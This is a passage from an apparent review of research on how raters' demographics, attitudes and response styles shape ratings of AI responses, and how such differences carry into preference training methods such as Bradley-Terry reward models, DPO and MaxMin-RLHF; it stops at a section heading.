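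Attitudes predict ratings of racist posts better than any demographic category does. Sap and colleagues measured racist beliefs with a questionnaire on denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. Scores had a correlation of −0.51 with how offensive people found the racist posts, compared with −0.37 for politics. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. For racist posts, they report associations only with attitudes, not with sex, race or politics. A racial difference would have been hard to detect because few of the raters were Black. Draetta, Lo and colleagues count 38 Black people among the 184 raters in the version of the data they used for *Testing LLMs’ Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection*.

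Jiang and colleagues found that attitudes common on the political right can push ratings in opposite directions. People high in right-wing authoritarianism, which includes cultural conservatism and respect for tradition, were more likely than moderates to call a text sexist. People who approve of hierarchies between social groups were less likely to do so, as were those high in hostile neosexism, which includes the belief that feminism unfairly disadvantages men. A survey that records only "conservative" groups all of these people together, so their differences from liberals may cancel out.

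The effect sizes in that study are not credible as general estimates. High authoritarianism multiplied the odds of a "sexist" label by about 14, yet raters with *very* high scores did not differ significantly from moderates. The 43 raters also hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02).

Experience of abuse may also matter more than group membership. Kumar and colleagues found that people who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of calling a comment toxic, and that LGBTQ people had 1.64 times the odds even with that experience held fixed. People who had seen others targeted had 0.78 times the odds, perhaps because they had become used to it. Li and colleagues found that experience of online toxicity was among the strongest predictors of higher harm ratings. In both studies, causation could partly run the other way, since a person who readily calls things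 toxic will also remember more toxic encounters. Kumar and colleagues asked about these experiences after people had rated the comments, which could have influenced the answers.

If experience of harassment explains how people rate toxicity, the difference between two groups in a survey depends on the share of each that has been harassed. That share could differ between Mechanical Turk and Prolific, or between 2021 and 2025, even if the effect of sex itself on ratings stayed the same.

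### What raters thought they were judging

Some apparent differences in values may come from raters understanding the task differently. The DICES instructions told raters to judge only the chatbot's last response, but many conversations contain offensive messages from the user. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to work out what each rater had actually done. They used a language model to list the features of each conversation, such as false claims by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot, and then fitted simple rules that predicted each rater's "unsafe" labels from combinations of these features. They compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

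Some raters called a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, even when the chatbot answered harmlessly. Better instructions could prevent this mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The instructions did not clearly cover this case, and the objections may reflect a real difference in opinion.

Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to each demographic group's majority vote. In one conversation, a user claims that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot responds kindly, then asks about Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, but older raters did not. In another, the chatbot says something that could be taken as medical advice about drinking tea for a cough. Raters with a college degree called this unsafe, while those with less education called it safe. Both cases are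 about misinformation, so these disagreements would not have shown up if raters had been asked only about rudeness.

These rules are better as a source of hypotheses than as evidence of what groups believe. This part of DICES has only 350 conversations, and a rule that separates two groups may rest on one or two of them. The analysis also used all 123 raters, including 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for careless work. Those 19 may account for some of the misread instructions.

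Homan and colleagues found a strong effect of age in DICES, but they contradict themselves on its direction. They report in one passage that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but conclude that younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. The other studies don't settle the matter. Kumar and colleagues found people under 35 stricter than those aged 35 to 44, while Pei and Jurgens found people over 60 the strictest.

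### Who ends up in the rater pool

For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 62 women and 61 men to rate the 350 conversations, then removed 5 of the women (8%) and 14 of the men (23%), mostly for working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. If many of those men had ticked "safe" throughout, removing them made men look stricter on average. If Ali and colleagues also excluded more of one sex, that could have widened or narrowed the sex difference they found.

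Goyal and colleagues selected raters even more strictly. Candidates answered 50 test questions, read an explanation whenever they got one wrong, and needed at least 75% correct to qualify. The company then chose the most accurate candidates for each pool. The test contained no ambiguous questions about African Americans or LGBTQ people, but it would still have favoured people who shared the developers' general standard of toxicity. The small differences between the pools may therefore understate the differences between untrained members of the same groups.

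Differences between countries can also look like differences between the sexes. Women are the majority of crowd workers in the United States but a minority in most other countries, according to research that Goyal and colleagues cite. Comparing women with men in an international pool therefore partly compares Americans with everyone else. This could be one reason for the unusual Wikipedia result, if its raters came from many countries.

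### How much a rater's group explains

In the study by Li and colleagues, ten demographic and psychological traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings. Allowing traits to act in combination raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompt, such as whether it involved harm to children, explained 27%. Their procedure did not select race as a useful predictor, though race slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children.

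Even 2.3% may be too high. With 100 raters, ten traits with no effect would be expected to fit about a tenth of the differences between raters' average scores by chance. If those differences made up a fifth of all the variation, the traits would appear to explain 2% of it. The same reasoning gives about 5% for the 24 predictors in the model with combinations. Li and colleagues point out that traits couldn't have explained much in any case, because most of the variation was between prompts.

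Group averages can also be almost identical in a large sample. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas. Across about 23,000 answers, women chose the more empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%. Men and women had the same figures for assertiveness and for impulsiveness. The questions were about what someone should do and included no offensive text, and the team did not compare races or political groups. The averages could also hide opposite preferences in particular dilemmas, as they did for toxicity in the news comments.

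The most robust result across these studies is that raters disagree a great deal and that their demographic group accounts for little of the disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.29 in POPQUORN, slightly below the values Ali and colleagues found within their own groups. The content of a text matters much more than the rater's group, and it can reverse the direction of a political difference. The evidence is also fairly consistent that people who have experienced online abuse judge texts more strictly, although only two of the studies measured this.

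The sex difference depends much more on the dataset. Kumar and colleagues' large study found no significant sex difference, so it is unlikely that women are generally stricter about toxicity by as much as Ali and colleagues found. Ali and colleagues' result may still be correct for responses about gender, but a developer who trained a model on women's ratings of general conversation should not expect the same gap. It is plausible that Black raters are modestly stricter, which would be compatible with most of these studies, including those that found no significant race difference.

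## Why some groups see more emotional awareness in the same response

It is unclear why Black raters and conservatives gave higher scores for emotional awareness than White raters and liberals in the survey by Ali and colleagues. A tendency to agree with any survey statement probably does not explain the whole gap, because it should have raised the same people's toxicity scores too, but it could explain part of it, especially for Black raters. Conservatives may have given some of their higher scores because they approved of responses that imitated a Republican voter.

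### Other studies of perceived empathy

Few studies compare how demographic groups rate a model's handling of emotions. *The Pursuit of Empathy* (BN, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) offers weak support for the racial difference. The researchers asked 116 people in the United States to rate replies to six messages from someone with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), such as "I had a panic attack at the grocery store. It was so embarrassing." The replies came from eight small models, each before and after extra training on such dialogues, and from the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5. Raters scored each reply from 1 ("not at all empathetic") to 5 ("extremely empathetic").

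Non-White raters gave Claude an average of 3.81, compared with 3.53 from White raters. The gaps were smaller for Granite 3.1 (3.68 against 3.49) and DeepSeek-R1 (3.56 against 3.50), and none was statistically significant. At most 40 of the raters were non-White, and 23 of those were Black. BN and colleagues emphasise that the gap was in the same direction across models, but the same people rated all of them, so a few generous raters could have raised every average. Non-White raters also gave higher scores to the weak Qwen models. A general tendency to give higher scores would explain that better than a preference for a particular kind of empathy.

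Men and women gave nearly identical empathy scores, as they did for emotional awareness in the survey by Ali and colleagues. BN and colleagues report significant differences by age and education, but the evidence for these is weaker than the reported significance suggests. People over 60 scored one model 0.16 standard deviations higher than younger people did, with a p-value of 0.004. Among 116 people, a difference that small would give a p-value of about 0.4 or higher, so the test must have treated each person's many ratings as independent.

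Asking raters to choose between two answers avoids the problem that some people give higher scores than others. Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Your Mileage May Vary*, analysed more than 1,300 such choices by about 200 people, most of them in the United Kingdom. Each person read two models' answers to a dilemma, such as a relative asking for money when you are short yourself, and picked the better one. The data include the raters' sex, age, country and education, but not their race or politics.

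The raters also filled in a questionnaire about their own cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) and affective empathy (sharing those feelings). Women scored higher than men on both, by about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. The more empathetic half of raters ranked Llama-3-70B first or second of nine models, although it came fifth overall. The less empathetic half ranked Qwen1.5-110B first or second. Women tended to rank Llama higher and Qwen lower than men did, so men and women could give the same average score for emotional awareness and still prefer different responses.

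Llama-3-70B used the fewest emotion words of the nine models, but in the example Wang and colleagues print, it spends nearly half its answer acknowledging the person's feelings before giving advice. Qwen1.5-110B used more words for reasoning, such as "think" and "because", and moved quickly to sentences the person could say. Llama also sounded more assertive. 56% of the verbs it used after "I" put the speaker in control, compared with 12.5% of Qwen's. Empathetic raters may care more about acknowledgement than about emotional vocabulary. With only nine models, the study can't show which of these features mattered, if any.

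Ranks also don't show how large a difference is. Qwen's rank differed by seven places between British and American raters, but only 26 raters were American. If the comparisons were spread evenly, Americans made about 20 comparisons per model, so chance could move a model several places.

### A template for empathy

Models tend to express empathy in much the same way. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared 303 responses from three models with 290 written by people, all answering Reddit posts from people seeking support. Other people rated the models' responses 4.14 to 4.20 for empathy on average, and the human responses 3.71.

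The researchers marked which of ten tactics each phrase used. Nearly all the models' responses restated what the person had said (97% to 100%) and told them that their feelings were normal or justified (90% to 96%). A typical response alternated between these two tactics, sometimes after expressing sympathy, and then moved on to advice and information. The fullest version of this template matched 83% to 90% of the models' responses and covered most of the text in those it matched. People varied more, and about 17% of them mentioned a similar experience of their own, which the models never did.

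The template may be why people like these responses, but the study doesn't prove it. Human writers also restated the problem in 91% of their responses and gave advice in 89%, so the models' higher scores could come from smoother writing or from how they combined the tactics. Raters may also disagree about whether a familiar phrase like "your feelings are valid" shows attention or is just a stock phrase.

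The example responses in Ali and colleagues' paper don't follow the template. The response praising women contradicts the user without acknowledging any annoyance, and the revenge fantasy shares the user's anger without offering advice. To score them, a rater has to decide whether correcting or echoing an emotion counts as considering it.

### Different ideas of emotional attention

Groups may really disagree about how much emotional awareness a response shows. Ali and colleagues suggest that Black Americans often attend more closely to emotional nuance and cultural sensitivity when they use AI. They cite two studies, one on whether models should imitate African American English and one on Black users of AI writing tools.

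Closer attention to emotional nuance doesn't by itself predict higher scores. A rater who notices nuance should score considerate responses higher and careless ones lower, which would spread the scores out without necessarily raising the average. Explaining a higher average requires a further assumption, such as that Black raters recognise consideration in responses that White raters find cold. The explanation also applies only to Black raters, and the survey's Black raters may have included people in Germany.

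The two groups also gave higher scores for sensitivity and openness, which the survey defined partly as being "thoughtful, encouraging, and open", but this may not be a separate finding. For *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who use AI for emotional support. They had expected understanding someone's feelings, sharing those feelings and seeming human to be three separate qualities, but users did not distinguish between them in their answers. Raters may similarly have based their scores for emotional awareness and sensitivity on a single impression of warmth.

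### Expectations of a machine

Raters knew they were judging a machine, since the survey defined emotional awareness as an ability of a language model. According to research that Gueorguieva and colleagues review, people find a response less empathetic when they are told that an AI wrote it. If Black raters and conservatives mark AI responses down less for being written by a machine, they would give higher scores for emotional awareness and sensitivity, but not necessarily for toxicity, gender bias or helpfulness. The survey found this pattern, but the explanation only fits the results after the fact, because none of these studies measured whether the two groups mark AI responses down less.

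How other people have treated someone could also affect how much empathy they expect from a chatbot. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) notes that people who often use AI for support tend to lack access to human support. *Examining Linguistic Differences in Electronic Health Records for Diverse Patients With Diabetes* cites evidence that Black patients in the United States are less likely than White patients to receive empathetic responses from clinicians. Someone used to less sympathy might be more impressed by a moderately attentive chatbot, or might equally have become quicker to notice indifference.

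Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that a humanlike manner mattered more to users in Britain and the United States than to those in continental Europe. In the survey by Ali and colleagues, however, Germans and Americans gave similar scores for emotional awareness, so people who want different things from a machine don't always score it differently.

### The roles the model played

By a rough calculation, the responses that imitated a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy could alone explain why conservatives gave higher scores. This assumes that each of the five instructions produced a fifth of the responses, and that conservatives and liberals agreed on the responses from the other three. The overall odds ratio of 1.271 would then require an odds ratio of about 1.8 for the Republican and patriarchal responses. If 40% of liberals called those responses emotionally aware, about 55% of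 conservatives would have to, which seems plausible for openly political text. If only the Republican responses mattered, the odds ratio would have to be about 3.3, or 69% of conservatives against 40% of liberals, which is harder to believe.

Partisan approval probably isn't the whole explanation for conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness, unless it affects how warm a response seems much more than how offensive it seems. If conservatives liked these responses, they should also have found them less toxic and less biased, but their odds ratios were 0.941 for toxicity and 1.039 for gender bias, and neither is clearly different from 1.

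This explanation explains little about Black raters' judgments, because none of the instructions mentioned race and the regression compared Black and White raters with the same politics.

### Habits of answering

People also differ in how they use a rating scale, whatever the question. Survey researchers call these habits response styles. The two that matter here are agreeing with statements regardless of what they say and choosing the ends of the scale.

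In *Yea-saying, Nay-saying, and Going to Extremes*, Bachman and O'Malley (1984) found that Black respondents in three national surveys of Americans aged 15 to 23 chose the extreme answers more often than White respondents, particularly at the "agree" end. Southern respondents agreed more often, but accounting for region did little to reduce the racial difference. In survey data on older Americans from 2010 to 2020, Morales (2026) found a large difference in agreeing between White respondents and Latinos interviewed in Spanish, and a smaller one between White and Black respondents.

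The way people use a rating scale can make groups appear to differ when they don't. *The Impacts of Response Styles on Black-White Differences in Self-Esteem* reports on six national samples of high school students. Black students scored higher than White students on the full self-esteem scale, but the gap disappeared when the researchers used a scoring method that limited the effect of extreme answers.

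Ali and colleagues merged their survey's five answer options into three, which had a similar effect, and they still found a gap in ratings of emotional awareness. Extreme answering could still matter a little if it also made Black raters less likely to choose "neutral".

A habit of agreeing would survive the merging, but it should raise the scores on all five statements, including "this response is toxic". These are the odds ratios in the survey:

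| Quality | Black against White raters | Conservatives against liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional awareness | 1.436 | 1.271 |
| Sensitivity and openness | 1.582 | 1.279 |
| Helpfulness | 1.112 | 1.004 |
| Toxicity | 1.015 | 0.941 |
| Stereotypical gender bias | 0.997 | 1.039 |

If a general tendency to agree were the only reason for Black raters' odds ratio of 1.436 for emotional awareness, their odds ratio for toxicity should be about as high. It is 1.015, and the upper end of its 95% interval is 1.24. For conservatives, the upper end of the toxicity interval is 1.12, also below their odds ratio of 1.271 for emotional awareness. A tendency to agree is therefore very unlikely to explain either gap on its own.

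A general tendency to agree with statements could explain part of the gap in emotional awareness if a real difference in opinion cancelled its effect on toxicity ratings. Suppose this tendency multiplies Black raters' odds of agreeing by 1.21 on every statement. Suppose they also think better of the responses, which multiplies their odds by 1.19 for emotional awareness and divides them by 1.19 for toxicity. The combined odds ratios would be 1.44 for emotional awareness and 1.02 for toxicity, almost exactly as in the survey. The tendency to agree would then account for about half of the gap in emotional awareness.

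This explanation requires Black raters to find the responses less toxic than White raters do, but other studies mostly found Black raters equally strict or slightly stricter. It also predicts that helpfulness ratings would rise as much as emotional awareness ratings. The estimate for helpfulness is lower, although its interval is wide (roughly 0.88 to 1.40).

Some groups may also be more inclined to agree with statements only when they are favourable, perhaps out of politeness or generosity. This would raise their scores for emotional awareness and sensitivity without changing those for toxicity and bias. Helpfulness ratings are the best check, because calling a response helpful is also favourable. The odds ratio for helpfulness is almost exactly 1 for conservatives, which counts against this explanation. It is 1.112 for Black raters, and the survey is too small to show clearly that their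 results for helpfulness and emotional awareness differ.

Black Americans don't give more favourable ratings to everything. *Racial And Ethnic Disparities In Patient Experience Of Care* (Nguyen, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) found that Black patients in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, reported slightly worse care than White patients. But the Black patients may have received worse care, so this doesn't rule out a tendency to rate more generously when everyone judges the same text.

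The survey is limited in what it can show about raters' tendency to agree, because its quality checks would have excluded the most habitual agreers and its regression left out education and income. According to *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, several studies found a stronger tendency to agree among Americans with less education or lower social status. If the Black and White raters differed in education, that difference could explain some of the apparent effect of race.

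### Data that would separate the explanations

Ali and colleagues have published their data, so someone could already compare conservatives and liberals under each instruction. The data include about 200 ratings from conservatives per instruction, which should be enough to show the gaps if the role-play explanation is right.

The survey had only one statement for each quality, so it can't separate a habit of agreeing from real opinion. *Measuring single constructs by single items* explains that this requires statements worded in both directions. If the survey added a statement such as "this response overlooks the user's emotions", people who agree by habit would tend to accept both statements, while people who really see more emotional awareness would reject the new one. The wording needs care, since *The Influence of Item Characteristics on Acquiescence among Latino Survey Respondents* found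 less habitual agreement with negated and ambiguous statements.

Researchers could also add a few responses whose rating should be obvious, such as one that ignores a grieving user and changes the subject. If Black raters scored even that response higher than other raters did, the difference would probably come from how they use the scale. Health researchers have used this approach for ratings of medical care. In *Less use of extreme response options by Asians to standardized care scenarios*, Mayer, Elliott and colleagues (2016) gave different groups the same descriptions of care and concluded that Asian respondents' avoidance of extreme answers may explain some of the differences in patient surveys.

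Researchers could test whether expectations of machines contribute to the gap between groups by telling half the raters that a person wrote the response. If the gap shrank among those raters, those expectations would be part of the cause. Repeating Wang and colleagues' experiment and recording raters' race and politics would show whether the groups prefer different responses when they have to choose between two.

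## When a difference in ratings changes the training signal

In the survey by Ali and colleagues, conservatives were more likely than liberals to call a response emotionally aware. On its own, that would hardly change a model trained on conservatives' ratings, because preference training uses only the differences between responses. A group's ratings lead to a different model if the group ranks responses differently, distinguishes between them more or less consistently, or gives more of them the same score. The survey's regression estimated one overall shift for each group, so its results don't show whether the groups differed in any of these ways.

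### Shifted scores and reversed scores

Suppose a rater's opinion of a response's emotional awareness is a number, and the rating form turns this number into one of five answers, with cutoffs at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Opinions between −0.5 and 0.5 become a 3 ("neutral"), and those between 0.5 and 1.5 become a 4 ("agree"). If a strict group of raters places a curt reply at 0.2 and a warm one at 0.9, the replies score 3 and 4, and the warm reply is marked as the better of the two.

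Suppose a more generous group's opinion of every response is 0.5 higher. It places the two replies at 0.7 and 1.4, so both score 4. The group still thinks the warm reply is better, but its ratings no longer show this, and the pair is lost. The same shift can also create pairs. Two replies that the strict group places at 0.7 and 1.4 tie at 4, while the generous group places them at 1.2 and 1.9 and scores them 4 and 5.

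Real ratings are noisier than this. With the random variation assumed in the survey's regression, the strict group would score the warm reply higher in 50% of pairs, the curt reply higher in 29%, and the two equally in 21%. For the generous group, the figures would be 48%, 27% and 25%. Excluding ties, the warm reply would score higher about 64% of the time in both groups. The shift of 0.5 is also larger than the largest group difference the survey found in toxicity or emotional awareness, which was 0.36.

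A third group might rate the curt reply 0.9 and the warm one 0.2. Its average score would match the strict group's, so a regression like the survey's would show no difference between them, but preference pairs built from the third group's ratings would train a model to prefer the opposite reply. Conservatives and liberals, or Black and White raters, may therefore have ranked the responses differently for toxicity, even though the survey found no clear difference in their overall scores. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, disagreements over individual news comments cancelled out in this way.

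GRPO, the other training method in the study, also removes most of a level difference, because it subtracts the average reward of each batch. Some of the difference remains because Ali and colleagues converted the five emotional awareness ratings into unevenly spaced rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Moving from "neutral" to "agree" adds 0.3 to the reward, while moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" adds 0.2.

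### Consistency and ties

Two groups of raters can agree on which response is better and still produce training signals of different strength. If one group prefers the warm reply in 90% of its pairs, the Bradley-Terry model scores that reply 2.2 higher than the alternative, which is ln(0.9/0.1). If another group prefers it in 60%, the difference is only 0.4, or ln(0.6/0.4). A model trained on the second group's ratings would also shift toward warm replies, but by less.

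The pairs don't show why a group rates inconsistently. Its members may see little difference between the responses, disagree with one another, or rate carelessly. A gap between two group-specific models could therefore come from noisier ratings in one group, even if both groups had the same values.

A developer can drop ties, which loses data, or break them at random, which adds noise. Ali and colleagues don't say how they handled them. Choosing one winner can also hide that several responses were good. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. Training on a single winner would ignore the other acceptable responses.

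The 79% figure doesn't show that participants agreed on which responses were acceptable. They accepted 65% of all the responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The study is still good evidence that people often find several answers acceptable.

Groups can also rank responses differently only if the responses differ in ways the groups disagree about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 models. They conclude that the usual ways of collecting preference data miss much of this diversity because the candidate responses are too alike. The survey by Ali and colleagues probably had less of this problem, since its instructions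 produced Republican, patriarchal, empathetic and egalitarian responses to choose from.

### When the two scores come from different people

A level difference cancels only if the same group scored both responses in a pair. In pooled data, a woman may have scored one response for toxicity and a man the other. If the two responses were equally toxic, the sex difference in the survey implies that the man's score would be the less toxic one in about 54% of pairs where the scores differ.

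If raters are assigned to responses at random, a difference in ratings between groups of raters adds noise but favours no response on average. It becomes a bias when the assignment isn't random. Suppose men give higher ratings than women, and a company had its old model rated mostly by women and its new model mostly by men. The new model's responses would win too many pairs, even if neither sex saw any difference between the models.

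Splitting the data by group doesn't remove the noise, because people in the same group also differ in how strictly they rate. If raters' personal tendencies had a standard deviation of 1 on the regression's scale, two randomly chosen women would differ by 1.1 on average, whereas the average woman and the average man differed by 0.2.

Pairing scores from different people can even reverse which response scores higher more often. Suppose 60 of 100 raters give the response praising women a 4 for emotional awareness and the complaints a 3, while the other 40 give the praise a 1 and the complaints a 5. If each pair uses one person's two scores, the praise scores higher in 60% of pairs. If each pair combines scores from two randomly chosen people, the praise scores higher only when both belong to the group of 60, which happens 36% of the time. The complaints score higher in the other 64%.

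When pairs combine scores from different raters, a minority with strong opinions can outweigh a majority with mild ones. A minority that habitually chooses the ends of the scale can do the same, because its scores look like those of raters with strong opinions.

### How the central study formed its pairs

Nearly all the pairs in the study must combine scores from different people, because each rater scored only five of the 1,761 responses and each prompt had at most five responses. Even if every prompt had all five responses in the pool, we would expect only about 25 cases in the whole survey where one person scored two responses to the same prompt.

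A small group's scores can also form only a limited number of pairs. Black raters gave 690 scores for emotional awareness, which could form at most about 540 pairs comparing two responses to the same prompt, and some of those would be ties. If the team picked the 1,761 responses at random from the 37,884 it had generated, most prompts would have only one response in the pool, and the number of pairs would fall to about 25. That is very little to train on, so the team probably chose responses in sets or formed pairs in some other way.

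Ali and colleagues define the "accept" and "reject" labels by comparing two responses, and their DPO formula uses a single prompt for both. But when they describe how they combined raters' answers, they refer to a "label" for each response. That would also fit a rule that judges each response separately, for example by accepting everything that a rater did not call toxic.

A fixed cut-off of that kind would let level differences into the training data. Some responses would pass on men's ratings but fail on women's, even if both groups ranked the responses in the same order. The paper refers readers to an online repository called AlignCure for its code, but a search did not find the exact pairing rule, so it is unclear how much of the survey's level differences reached the models.

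### What a 70–30 split teaches a model

Pooling also matters when each pair comes from one person. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B. The Bradley-Terry model represents this as a difference in reward:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

This is the right summary of how people voted, but it doesn't determine how often the trained model will write A. That also depends on $\beta$, which sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. For both RLHF and DPO, the theoretical end point is:

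$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{start}}(A)}{P_{\text{start}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the starting model was equally likely to write A and B, the trained model would choose A this often:

| $\beta$ | 70% of raters prefer A | 51% of raters prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 60% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 98% |

With a $\beta$ of 1, the model reproduces the split among the raters. With stronger optimization (a smaller $\beta$), it almost always writes A, even though 30% of raters preferred B. If that 30% comes mostly from one demographic group, the group's preference nearly disappears from the model's output, even though its ratings were in the data.

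In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best strategy is always to give the response with the highest reward, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. They call this extreme case "preference collapse". The proof assumes that the model can represent any mixture of responses and that training finds the exact optimum. Real training stops earlier, which weakens the effect.

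The penalty also distorts the result by keeping the trained model close to the starting model. If 70% of raters prefer A but the starting model chose it only 10% of the time, then with a $\beta$ of 1 and a perfect reward model, the trained model would choose A only 21% of the time. If the starting model almost never chose A, the trained model would almost never choose it either.

Xiao and colleagues found such lopsided starting points in two small models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. When a model generated two responses to the same prompt, one was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect length is part of the reason. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words, so a long response has a much lower probability than a short one.

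The finding is less alarming than the name "preference collapse" suggests, because a model can express the same opinion in many wordings, and a low probability for one wording doesn't mean the opinion has disappeared. The experiment compared individual responses and did not test whether the models stopped expressing minority views.

To correct this, Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a reward for varied output, chosen so that the model would give each response as often as raters preferred it. Applying this reward directly made OPT-1.3B produce unreadable text. Restricting it to responses that had a reasonably high probability under the starting model reduced the mismatch by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. Whether a developer should want a match depends on the question. For example, few developers would want a model to insult 30% of its users because 30% of raters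 preferred an insulting response.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

The training data usually don't identify who made each comparison. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information "hidden context". It includes anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a rater's politics, mood or understanding of the instructions.

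They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to any response.

Under this rule, the majority's favourite doesn't always win. Suppose 60 raters prefer A to B and B to C, and 40 prefer B to C and C to A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 100 to 0. On average, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, so the reward model ranks B first. Without C, A would have come first. A developer's choice of which responses to include can therefore decide which group's favourite wins.

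Raters can also influence the outcome by lying. If the 60 claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. People paid for a few minutes of rating have little reason to do this, but an organised group that wanted to change a chatbot's politics might.

The Borda count also does not reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% gain 20 points. The average benefit is 3.2 points, but a reward model trained on users' comparisons learns to leave the grants out.

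Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every algorithm that learns from comparisons alone fails in some cases to rank responses by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct if disagreement acts like random noise of the same kind for every response. It can be wrong when people disagree sharply about some responses, as Black and White raters did about the one on the lynching tree, and hardly at all about others.

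The theory doesn't carry over directly to the study by Ali and colleagues, because it assumes that the same hidden context applies to both responses in a comparison. When the two scores come from different people, differences in how high those people tend to rate and how strongly they feel can change which response wins, as in the 60–40 example about praise and complaints.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to detect hidden context by predicting a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the text of the conversation explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the combined data. The method can detect that raters are applying different standards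 without information about who they are. It might miss differences between demographic groups, which are much smaller than those between people given different instructions.

### Small groups and a single reward model

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove an "impossibility result" about groups with different preferences in *MaxMin-RLHF*. If two groups contribute to the same data, the pooled preference is a weighted average of theirs. Black raters made up 12.6% of the central survey. If 60% of them preferred response A and the other raters were evenly split, 51% of all raters would prefer A. A single reward model trained on the pooled ratings would score the two responses almost equally.

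The theorem gives a minimum for how much worse a group fares with the shared model than with one trained only on its own preferences:

$$\text{gap} \;\geq\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L} \cdot \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)}{D^2}$$

$\eta$ is the group's share of the data, and $\epsilon$ measures how much its preferences differ from the others'. The constants $\lambda$, $L$ and $D$ depend on the reward model's features and the training objective. The guaranteed gap grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences get more distinctive. The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of limited size, that training penalizes movement away from the starting model, and that $\epsilon$ is above zero.

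"Impossibility" is a strong word for this theorem, which shows only that one model can't be the best possible for groups that want different things. It doesn't show that the shared model serves any group badly, and when groups differ only slightly, the guaranteed gap is small. That gap may be even smaller than the formula suggests, because the proof sketch squares the difference in rewards, while the theorem uses $\epsilon$ unsquared.

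Chakraborty and colleagues also tested how reward models treat a minority, using GPT-4 to play raters from two groups with different preferences. They varied the size of the groups and measured how often the reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Correct for majority | Correct for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

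Most of the harm came from moving from equal numbers to 2:1, where the reward model already did no better than chance for the minority. But GPT-4 simulated each group by following written instructions about what that group wanted, so the groups' preferences were clear and opposed. Men and women in the central survey disagreed far more within each sex than between the sexes, so an imbalance in their numbers should matter much less.

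The proposed remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a separate reward model for each group and then repeatedly adjusts the language model to help whichever group it currently serves worst. In one test, GPT-4 used each group's standards to compare responses with the original model's. The MaxMin model won 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60% for the other. A model trained on a 10:1 mixture of majority and minority data won 55% for the majority and 45% for the minority.

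Balancing the groups may achieve much of the same benefit. A model trained on equal numbers from both groups had win rates of 56% and 52%. It did worse than MaxMin, but with only 50 test prompts, the difference could be due to chance. In another experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and MaxMin produced reviews that were both. That is easier than resolving a conflict where pleasing one group means displeasing the other.

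MaxMin can also work without demographic labels, by grouping raters by their preferences. These groups don't have to match sex, politics or race. But the method needs several comparisons from each person, so it would not work on the data from Ali and colleagues, where almost nobody scored two responses to the same prompt.

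## What models trained on one group's ratings did

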